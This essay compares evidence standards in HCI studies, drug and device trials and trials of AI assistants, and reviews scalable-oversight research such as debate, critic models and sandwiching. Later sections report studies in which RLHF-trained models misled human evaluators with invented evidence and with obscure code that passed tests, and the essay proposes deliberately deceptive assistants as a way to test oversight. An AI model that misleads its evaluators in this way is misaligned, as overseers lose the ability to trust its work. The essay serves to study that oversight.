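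One of those groups found only 55% of the problems. The guide also cites Spool and Schroeder, who gave people more open tasks and estimated that five users would find only 35% of the problems. That implies a $p$ of about 0.08, at which a test would need 22 users to find 85%. Using an AI assistant is probably more like these open tasks, since people can ask it almost anything.

Defects also differ in how often they appear. Suppose half of an assistant's defects each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 3%. The average is again about 32%, but five users will find 99% of the common defects and 14% of the rare ones, or 57% overall. The rare ones may be the most serious, such as a refund policy the assistant made up.

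Small groups can work in a usability test because one confused user is enough to show that a defect exists. Estimating a benefit takes more people, since one user's speed shows very little about the average. For studies that compare two interfaces, the guide suggests groups of 8 to 25, with 10 to 12 as a sensible starting point. With 12 people in each of two groups, a study has 80% power only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which few assistants will achieve.

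The guide also suggests testing people in batches and ending a comparison early once it produces a significant result. Stopping early saves money when the aim is to find defects, but in a comparison it raises the rate of false positives, as with the team that tests its data after each fifth of the participants. Clinical trialists also check results early, but they set stricter thresholds for those checks in advance.

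### What gets published at CHI

*Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined every paper from the 2014 CHI conference. Of the 560 user studies that reported a sample size, the smallest had one participant and the largest had 916,000. The most common size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% had fewer than 30 participants. In-person usability tests averaged 16 people and in-person experiments averaged 20, a small increase given that experiments usually have to estimate a difference.

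Caine argues that no fixed sample size makes a sample valid. Each additional participant adds information, but less than the one before. Going from 12 people to 24 shrinks the standard error by 29%, while going from 120 to 132 shrinks it by only 5%. Caine also warns that reviewers sometimes call a sample too small when they dislike a paper for reasons they can't explain. Caine's criticism is fair when reviewers apply one cut-off to every study, but it doesn't mean 12 people are enough for every claim. For quantitative studies, Caine wants reviewers to insist on a power analysis.

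In-person experiments in which everyone tried every condition had 17 participants on average. Caine calculates that a study of this size with two conditions has a 49% chance of detecting a large effect, which looks too pessimistic. The usual formula for paired comparisons gives 49% for an effect half the standard deviation of the differences between each participant's two scores, which researchers normally call medium. For a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, the chance is about 87%.

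For more recent figures, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract statistics from the CHI papers of 2019 to 2023. Their paper, *Small, Medium, Large?*, covers 599 papers with effect sizes that they could convert to a common scale. The median sample was 50 in studies that compared separate groups and 28.5 in studies that compared the same people under different conditions. These figures don't show that samples have grown since 2014, because Caine also counted interviews and other studies without statistics. Among studies that compared separate groups, the median was 244 in security and privacy but 24 in mixed and augmented reality, where researchers need special equipment.

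For comparisons of separate groups, a medium effect at CHI was $d = 0.44$. Two groups of 25 would detect it only about one time in three, and 80% power would require 81 people per group. With 25 per group, an estimate must also be at least about 0.55 to reach significance, so every significant result would exaggerate a true effect of 0.44 by a quarter or more. Studies that test the same people in each condition have more power. With 28 participants and the medium effect for such studies, 0.52, power is roughly 75% if the effect is measured against the spread of each person's difference between conditions.

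Even these calculations are probably too optimistic. Ortloff and colleagues point out that publication bias inflates the effects in published papers, and some papers report effect sizes only for significant results. If the true medium effect is 0.22, a study with two groups of 25 would detect it about 12% of the time. Few HCI researchers seem to calculate power before they start a study. Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier count that found a power analysis in only five of 519 experimental CHI papers.

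It makes sense to start with small studies when a technology is new, because the size of the effect is unknown, prototypes are scarce, and a large trial of a bad design wastes money. Caine accepts this and concludes that small studies in particular should be replicated. But HCI researchers seldom replicate studies, so the first small study of a technology is often the only one.

CHI papers also report little about their pilot studies. *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"* (Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos, 2026) used a language model to classify 904 CHI papers containing the term "pilot study". By its classification, 22% gave detailed findings from the pilot and 6% gave none. The exact percentages are uncertain, because people who checked the model's classifications of the papers' structure often found them wrong. The paper contrasts this with medicine, which has definitions, reporting checklists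 and a journal for pilot and feasibility studies.

### How medicine builds up to a claim

Clinical research also begins with small studies. In a phase 1 trial, researchers typically give a new drug to a few dozen people to look for side effects and a safe dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works and use the results to help choose the dose. The company runs a confirmatory, or pivotal, trial only after these phases, to find out whether the drug benefits patients. Thirty people are enough for a phase 1 trial because nobody may use it to claim that the drug works.

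Researchers register the confirmatory trial and its primary outcome before the trial begins. Many large trials also have an independent monitoring committee that sees each arm's results while the trial is running. It can recommend stopping early because of harm, or because the benefit is already clear under rules set in advance. The people running the trial don't see these results, so they can't adjust the trial to improve them.

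SPIRIT is a checklist of what a trial's protocol should contain, and CONSORT is a checklist for the published report. Both were revised in 2025. Their 2020 extensions, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, cover trials of AI systems. Under both extensions, researchers should state which version of the system they tested, what skills its users needed, and how its output affected decisions. Under CONSORT-AI, they should also report any analysis of the system's errors.

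DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a checklist for an earlier stage, in which a small number of clinicians use an AI system to help make decisions about real patients. Studies that follow it should report how the clinicians used the system, what went wrong, how their use changed with practice, and whether anyone modified the system during the study. Of these documents, DECIDE-AI is closest to what HCI researchers do well. It treats a small study of people using a system as preparation for a larger trial.

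A reporting checklist such as CONSORT makes flaws in a trial's design easier to see, but it can't fix them. Ortloff and colleagues cite evaluations suggesting that reports are more complete in journals that endorse CONSORT, though problems remain. In its guide for authors, CHI asks them to describe their statistics in "significant detail" but doesn't list what to include.

Regulators continue to collect evidence after a drug goes on sale because trials can miss rare side effects. If one occurs in one patient in 5,000, then by the usability formula, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of including even one case.

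### One pivotal trial or two

To sell a new drug in the US, a company must provide "substantial evidence of effectiveness". The standard of two pivotal trials dates from the 1960s, according to BioPharma Dive. Since 1997, the law has also let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory evidence of how the drug works or data on related drugs.

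In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the agency's default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, explain what the second trial had contributed. If a drug does nothing, a trial at the usual 5% level has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that two independent trials both do so is

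$$0.025^2=0.000625$$

or about 6 in 10,000. They argue that researchers now understand how drugs work well enough to make a second trial unnecessary in most cases, and that a pivotal trial can cost between 30 and 150 million dollars. They add that two trials give false reassurance if both use a poor control arm or a dubious outcome.

Two trials with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time, even if the drug works as well as expected. A single larger trial can match both this success rate and the pair's false-positive rate of 6 in 10,000 if it uses a threshold of $p<0.00125$. It needs about 1.6 times as many people as one ordinary trial, while the pair needs twice as many, so it protects against chance more efficiently. It offers less protection against a mistake at one set of hospitals or an unusual group of patients, because nobody repeats it elsewhere.

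The FDA's new default of a single pivotal trial was a smaller change than it sounded. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new approvals already relied most often on one study, and warns that this raises concerns about the strength of the evidence. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior FDA officials were also concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

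In June 2026 the FDA issued a revised, non-binding draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* notes that the draft widens the circumstances in which one trial should be enough, and that both Prasad and Makary have since left their posts. The European Medicines Agency is stricter. It has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are "exceptionally compelling" and the statistical evidence is considerably stronger than $p<0.05$.

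Prasad and Makary also say the FDA may still ask for more trials when a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", or when the outcome is short-term, unstable or a surrogate (a stand-in for the benefit that patients care about). An afternoon-long trial of a general-purpose assistant that measured minutes per ticket would meet both conditions. By the FDA's approach, one such trial would probably not be enough.

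### Devices, software and chatbots

US rules for medical devices vary with the device's risk and are mostly less demanding than those for drugs. A high-risk device, such as a heart valve, generally needs clinical evidence that it is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often doesn't require a new clinical trial.

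Some software that supports clinicians' decisions isn't legally a medical device. To be exempt, it must let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation and must not analyse medical images, among other conditions. A general chatbot usually falls outside the device rules too, as long as its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment. Whether a system needs evidence before release therefore depends largely on its stated purpose. For example, an AI system that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram has to satisfy a regulator, but a chatbot may not, even if millions of people ask it about a lump.

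Comparing each new device with an earlier one can also let performance decline over successive versions. Suppose a regulator lets each new version of a screening system miss up to 20% more cancers than its predecessor. If four versions in a row each miss 18% more, all four pass, but the last misses almost twice as many as the original ($1.18^4=1.94$). The same could happen to an assistant if its developer compares each update only with the previous version.

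### A clinical trial of AI in breast screening

One example of a confirmatory test of an AI assistant is the Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

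Gommers and colleagues registered the trial and chose interval cancers as the primary outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Interval cancers are a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because a system can find more cancers by picking up ones that would never have caused harm.

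Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 without it, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Its upper limit is just inside the trial's 20% non-inferiority margin, so AI-supported screening met the criterion for non-inferiority, but the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Showing a 12% reduction in such a rare outcome, with 80% power, would take about 590,000 women per arm.

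A secondary outcome looked more impressive, with radiologists using AI detecting 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with 73.8% for those without AI. Radiologists in both arms correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* adds that, in earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers detected by 29%.

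The detection rate can rise without any fall in interval cancers, because the formula counts every extra cancer found at screening as a success. Combined with the arm sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it, and 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others may have been harmless. If the number of interval cancers had not fallen, the detection rate with AI would still have risen to 78.4%.

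Even so, this is much stronger evidence than most assistants have. The control arm received usual Swedish care, the outcome matters to patients, and the researchers specified beforehand how much worse a result they would accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety check of the first 80,033 women, which found no sign that AI reduced cancer detection. But this is one trial in one country. Where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI would save less work and might affect detection differently.

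### Trials of language models

*Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI points out things in images. Most randomized trials of language models in medicine are at an earlier stage. For example, the trials by Bean and colleagues and by Goh and colleagues used written cases instead of real patients.

By the standards of drug development, a model's score on medical questions would count as a laboratory result, which may justify a trial but can't replace one. Even a trial with written cases leaves practical questions unanswered. In Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial, the physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions but took about two minutes longer per case, which would add 40 minutes to a day with 20 patients. A trial in a clinic would have to show whether the better decisions are worth the lost appointments.

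Written cases also can't show harm to patients, and serious harm is usually rare. If 1% of people who consult a health chatbot have an emergency and wrongly stay at home, and a better assistant would halve that share, a trial would need almost 4,700 people per arm to detect the improvement with 80% power. Bean and colleagues' trial, with 600 responses per arm, was far too small to do so.

### How the two fields compare

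The table compares typical HCI practice with the rules for new drugs. Practice varies within both fields, and a good CHI experiment can be more convincing than a poor clinical trial.

| | HCI research at CHI | Clinical trials of new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the evidence is enough | Reviewers of a paper | A regulator |
| Number of participants | Median of 18 in 2014; more recently 50 for separate groups and 28.5 for repeated measures | Usually dozens in the first safety trial, and hundreds or thousands in a confirmatory trial |
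| Basis for the number | Often custom, cost or convenience | A power calculation for the primary outcome |
| Public plan | 6% of a sample of papers from 2022 | Normal for confirmatory trials |
| Pilot studies | Detailed findings in about a fifth of the papers that mention one | Separate reporting standards |
| What follows a promising small study | Often a new design or a new topic | A larger trial, if the company wants approval |
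| Evidence after release | Usually no formal requirement | Reports of side effects, and sometimes further studies |

Both fields start with small studies, and the main difference is what happens afterward. A small CHI experiment can be the last study of an interface because nobody is required to run another. This does little harm when the result is a design idea that other researchers can try, but it becomes a problem when a company cites the same experiment as proof that its product helps people.

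### Which clinical safeguards suit assistants

Trials of AI assistants tend to be larger than HCI experiments and smaller than clinical trials. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts had a median of 110 participants and ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000. A trial with 110 people split equally between two arms has 80% power to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation. It can detect smaller effects than the typical CHI experiment can, but it is too small to reliably detect many effects that would matter to an employer or a regulator.

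Paskov and colleagues sort the difficulties of these trials by how much they stem from language models themselves. Some, such as choosing the right measure, recruiting the right people and documenting what happened, are familiar from other fields, and the usual remedies still mostly work. Clinical safeguards against these problems carry over easily, because a company can register one primary outcome, publish its protocol and follow CONSORT for a chatbot trial as it would for a drug trial.

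Better reporting would be one of the easiest improvements. One expert complained that developers' reports on their models often leave out basic facts about these studies, such as whether participants had a day or a week for the task. For details that could help criminals, such as those in a study of biological weapons, the experts suggested tiered access, in which vetted reviewers see the full methods and the public gets a summary. Tiered access is only useful if the study is reported to someone, and three of the 16 studies were not expected to be published at all.

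Some trials of AI assistants also need the independent monitoring used in clinical medicine. A health chatbot could hurt people with dangerous advice before its trial ends, so someone outside the company should be able to stop the trial. A monitoring committee would be excessive for a trial of an assistant that helps with password resets.

Blinding and clean control groups are harder to copy. One expert contrasted control groups with internet access with patients in a drug trial, who probably couldn't get the drug elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues consider the standard remedies for both difficulties inadequate when the treatment is a language model.

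The Swedish trial suggests a partial substitute for blinding. Its radiologists must have known when they had AI support, but that knowledge could hardly change whether a woman developed symptoms a year later. A support desk could similarly measure whether the customer writes in again, which is safer than relying on the agent's own rating of the answer. Agents might still try harder because they have a new tool, but the result would no longer be their opinion of it.

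Medical trials can also compare a new drug with the existing one when nobody will go without treatment. The Swedish trial similarly used ordinary double reading as its control. In a study of support agents who already use a chatbot, the control group would keep its current tools.

The safeguard that fits assistants worst is the assumption that the treatment stays the same. A drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial, but a model may change. Paskov and colleagues consider such change the only difficulty truly specific to language models. Recording the version, as CONSORT-AI recommends, at least makes a known change visible. Freezing the version works for a short trial, but the Swedish results appeared almost five years after the first woman joined. In that time, a vendor releasing a new model every four months would have released 14.

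Repeating a trial for every model release isn't practical. One expert described reviewers asking why a study hadn't tried another model, as though the researchers could rerun the study like a benchmark.

Gradual rollouts may be the best way to run a randomized trial of an assistant in a workplace. Companies often can't give a new assistant to everyone at once, and one expert suggested that they work with researchers to learn from the delay. If a company with 40 support teams can equip ten of them a month, it can choose the order at random and use the teams still waiting as a control group. In the customer-service study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, managers chose the order. Randomizing it would have removed the main doubt about the results with little extra effort.

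A rollout tests the product people actually use, in their own jobs, and the company can repeat it with each major release. But the comparison ends when the last team gets access, and teams may share tips in the meantime. A short trial with a fixed model and separate arms avoids both problems, but its results apply less well to ordinary work. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy decisions should rest on several studies with different designs, because a design choice that strengthens one kind of validity often weakens another. The FDA's new default of one good trial supported by other kinds of evidence is similar, but for an assistant, much of the supporting evidence will have to come from people using later versions.

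## Whether assistants help people check the work of AI

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Once a model writes programs or proofs that its raters can't follow, training may favour work that merely looks right.

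Research on scalable oversight tries to keep people's judgements accurate when they can't judge a strong model's work alone, usually by giving them help from AI. A critic model can point out possible faults in another model's work. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws in it. A judge can also question a chat assistant. In each case the claim is that people can judge the work with this help, even if it comes from a model they have no reason to trust.

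### Testing with questions that experts can answer

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual test, called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and experts score the results only at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would then check it.

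The non-experts are in the position that everyone will be in once models surpass the experts. But their judgments can be scored only on questions whose answers someone already knows. Applying the result to stronger models assumes that those models' mistakes, and their arguments for them, will be no harder for people to see through. A single test can't show this, but a series of tests with a growing gap between model and judge could at least show whether the assistant helps less as the gap grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an analysis of four oversight games, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

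### The first human studies

Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest kind of help, a chat assistant. Five people answered 100 exam questions from many subjects, and five others answered 100 questions about short stories they had too little time to read. With the assistant, participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without help.

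These results come from only four people per task, so they are weak evidence about anyone else. On each task, one person did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions), and Bowman and colleagues left that person out because sandwiching requires judges who lack the relevant knowledge.

Beating the model also doesn't require an ability to spot its mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right on a share $m$ of the questions the person knows and a share $a$ of the others, the person's advantage over the model is

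$$\big[k+(1-k)a\big]-\big[km+(1-k)a\big]=k(1-m)$$

With $k$ at 40% and $m$ at 75%, the advantage is ten points. If a better model gets 99% of those questions right, the advantage falls to 0.4 points.

*Confirmation bias*, which reanalysed the transcripts, suggests that this strategy explains some of the gain on the exam questions. Participants exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. This evidence is fairly weak, because people probably also ask more about harder questions. The strategy can't explain the gain on the stories, which nobody had time to read.

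*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate using similar stories. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, helped either by two debaters or by a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When people played these roles, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When AI played them, the figures were 78% and 80%, and the difference was not significant. Judges thought the AI debaters were worse than the human ones at answering their opponents and providing evidence, which may explain why debate showed no advantage with AI.

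The ten-point difference between the human formats has a p-value of 0.04, from a test that treats every judgement as independent. But the same judges saw many debates, and their accuracy varied a lot. The two best got all 36 of their human debates right. If this clustering increased the variance of the comparison by just 10%, the difference would no longer be significant.

A larger follow-up, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), tested both people and models as judges. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that people again judged better with debate than with consultancy, this time with AI debaters. The follow-up also found that model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as the consultants did. An argument about stronger models needs evidence of this kind of trend, but this evidence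 comes from model judges rather than people.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied more realistic work. They trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. Some wrote their reviews from scratch, and others started from the critic's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to.

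Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. For naturally occurring mistakes, they preferred the model's reviews to the human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who used the critic wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so the humans helped mostly by removing false alarms.

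This study is the best early evidence on professional work, though the contractors came from the same pool that produced the critic's training data. The raters scored the written reviews, so the study doesn't directly show whether contractors with the critic would approve faulty code less often or reject sound code more often.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

*Confirmation bias* reports two newer experiments with much larger samples. In the smaller one, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine or the constructed language Lojban. They first answered alone and got 55% right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, which got 75% right when asked directly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate.

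With the model's help, people got 71% right, significantly less than the model alone. Those who had seen both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%. To see why help can leave people worse off than simply accepting the model's answer, let $q$ be the share of questions the model gets right, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge catches, and $r$ the share of its right answers that the judge rejects. The judge's accuracy on two-choice questions is

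$$q(1-r)+(1-q)\,c$$

Having people review the model's answers is better than accepting them all only if $(1-q)c$ is larger than $qr$, where $q$ is the model's accuracy, $c$ is the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and $r$ is the share of its right answers that they reject. In the experiment, people correctly overruled 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, or about 38%. The overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. The corrections raised accuracy by nine percentage points, and the mistaken rejections lowered it by 13.

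Judges have more trouble improving on a model's accuracy when the model is already good. If a model is right 95% of the time, judges who catch 38% of its mistakes improve on its accuracy only if they reject fewer than 2% of its right answers. Accuracy isn't always the right measure, though, since a missed fault in a safety review may do far more harm than a false alarm.

The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

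Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. The spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly three points worse to one point better with the list, so any average benefit on these questions was very small. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer, so better guidance might have worked. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, which is a small sample of the mistakes a model can make.

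Debate has done better in recent studies with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate outperformed consultancy by 10% overall.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study and involved 507 people. Each chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, then chose again after getting help from Claude Opus 4.5, which played either both debaters or a single consultant. Each person judged only one question, which avoids the problem of clustering except among people who discussed their answers in groups.

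Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group (about 92 people, judging by the percentages) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group (about 80). The rise is statistically significant, but part of it may be regression to the mean, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 people, 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with an interval from about six points lower to 24 points higher.

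Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, with other people or with AI models. Combining all three groups gives a fairer estimate because it uses more of the data. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after the debate, which is above chance. The benefit looks real but closer to ten points than 16, and judges who were wrong about 40% of the time would still be poor supervisors.

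None of these debate studies compared debate with the most obvious alternative, open consultancy, in which a single model argues for the answer it thinks is right. In most of them the consultant had to argue for an answer that the researchers assigned, and half of those answers were wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, and that model normally gives the answer it thinks is right. *Confirmation bias* reports that, as of March 2026, there was no known published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. Carro and colleagues used assigned answers, so their study doesn't fill this gap.

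### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Approval is a poor measure of oversight because a model can learn to win it without being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training causes this unintentionally. They compared people's judgements of two small models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

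For the reading task, they hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The readers had three minutes to check each answer against the text. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgements.

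Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
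|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. The trained reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models, so they weren't simply being less careful. Most of them, including nine of the ten students, made more mistakes with the trained models, although with so few students the programming result is only just significant (p = 0.049).

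Two years later, the human results stand, but the explanation for them has changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut off the texts too early. In their check, 86% to 88% of the shortened texts lacked the information the model needed to work out the right answer. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was never given the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. The programming task was less affected, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut off.

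Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two reading setups, using full texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer seemed to gain reward at the expense of accuracy. Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information on purpose, since real evaluators don't have time to read everything. But their paper had presented the training as standard practice without mentioning these limits.

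Nobody has repeated the human part of the experiment with the corrected models. I think the experiment is still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when training rewards persuasion and can't reward accuracy, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues themselves consider the danger plausible, especially for future models. The evaluators had no AI help, so the study shows why checkers may need an assistant but doesn't test whether one would help.

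### Model judges in place of people

Much of the research on debate uses a weaker language model as the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call such models "stand-ins for human judges" in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Model judges are attractive because researchers can collect many more decisions from them than from people. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

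Results from human and model judges often differ on whether debate helps. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly without debate, while the human judges started at about chance. Rahman and colleagues found that people were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for models playing people with particular beliefs, so a researcher who used only those models would have overestimated how well people judge.

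Results also vary between model judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. In separate experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible.

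A model judge can agree closely with people on average and still be biased. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches as well as the raters agreed with one another, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. Model judges can't show that a method keeps human judges accurate, but they are still useful for discarding bad designs cheaply. They are also the right subjects if a developer plans to have a model do the judging during training, a use that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines.

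### From proof of concept to confirmation

Researchers could fairly reply that they never claimed to settle the matter in many of these studies. Bowman and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and the chat assistant a "trivial baseline". They wanted to show that researchers could study oversight with existing models, and four participants were enough for that. Debates about stories hidden from the judge are artificial, but the debaters definitely know more than the judge, and every question has a known answer. *Confirmation bias* similarly presents its null results as applying only to the simple methods it tested.

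This is a good defence of the studies, but not of using them to justify relying on an oversight method. Several of the best-known experiments used the same collection of stories, and a judge who can't see the text is in a different position from an engineer who can see every line of a program but can't follow it. In a comment on this research, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate as an oversight method, calls the experiments since the original proposal "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments, one of debate's main problems. An obfuscated argument is a long case for a false claim in which even an honest opponent can't locate the error. He wants more experiments with human participants and more datasets that test for this problem.

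A confirmatory trial would use the people who would do the checking in practice, such as security engineers or the contractors who rate training data. Someone other than the method's inventors should recruit and train them. The tasks should be long pieces of work like those they would check on the job, including some with faults that experts have confirmed. Some of the faults should be mistakes a model made on its own, because faults that people insert may be easier or harder to find.

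The trial needs at least three arms: ordinary tools without AI, a plain chat assistant, and the method under test. Researchers should also score the model's own verdict on each piece of work, to see whether the judges add anything to it. A suitable primary outcome is the share of faulty work that judges accept, with a limit set in advance on how much sound work they may reject. Without that limit, an assistant could succeed by making judges suspicious of everything.

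Suppose judges without AI accept 40% of faulty work, and the trial should detect a fall to 30%. At 80% power, this would take about 353 independent judgements of faulty work per arm. If each judge reviews 20 faulty pieces and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the trial needs about 52 judges per arm. Detecting a further fall from 30% with a chat assistant to 25% with a debate would take about 181 judges per arm. Judges would also need sound work to review. If each judge reviews 20 sound pieces as well, and each piece takes 20 minutes, three arms of 52 judges would take about 2,100 hours. At $50 an hour, that is roughly $104,000, not including the cost of preparing the tasks.

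The trial should also include assistants that are wrong or deceptive by design. A critic could overlook a serious fault and point out trivial ones, a chat assistant could defend faulty work, and both sides in a debate could argue for wrong answers. Judges should know that this may happen but not when. Telling an ordinary model to lie is probably too easy a test, because models trained to be truthful tend to argue badly for false answers. Researchers would need to train the deceptive assistant to persuade people and give it as much preparation as the honest one.

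Deception that researchers plant in a model may differ from deception that arises by itself. Wen and colleagues tried a method that detects deception from a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognizing wrong programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF. A trial should therefore also include models that have become misleading through ordinary training, whenever researchers can find them.

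Studies should report results for honest and deceptive assistants separately. Suppose judges accept 40% of faulty work without help, 20% with an honest critic, and 60% with a deceptive one. If one critic in ten is deceptive, judges accept 24% on average, which looks like a success. But they do worse than with no help when the critic is deceptive, and those are the cases that oversight is meant to catch.

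## Trials of whether an assistant helps with dangerous tasks

When a trial tests whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, the burden of proof reverses, because a finding that the model helps is a reason to add safeguards. A trial that is too small will probably find no effect, and the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

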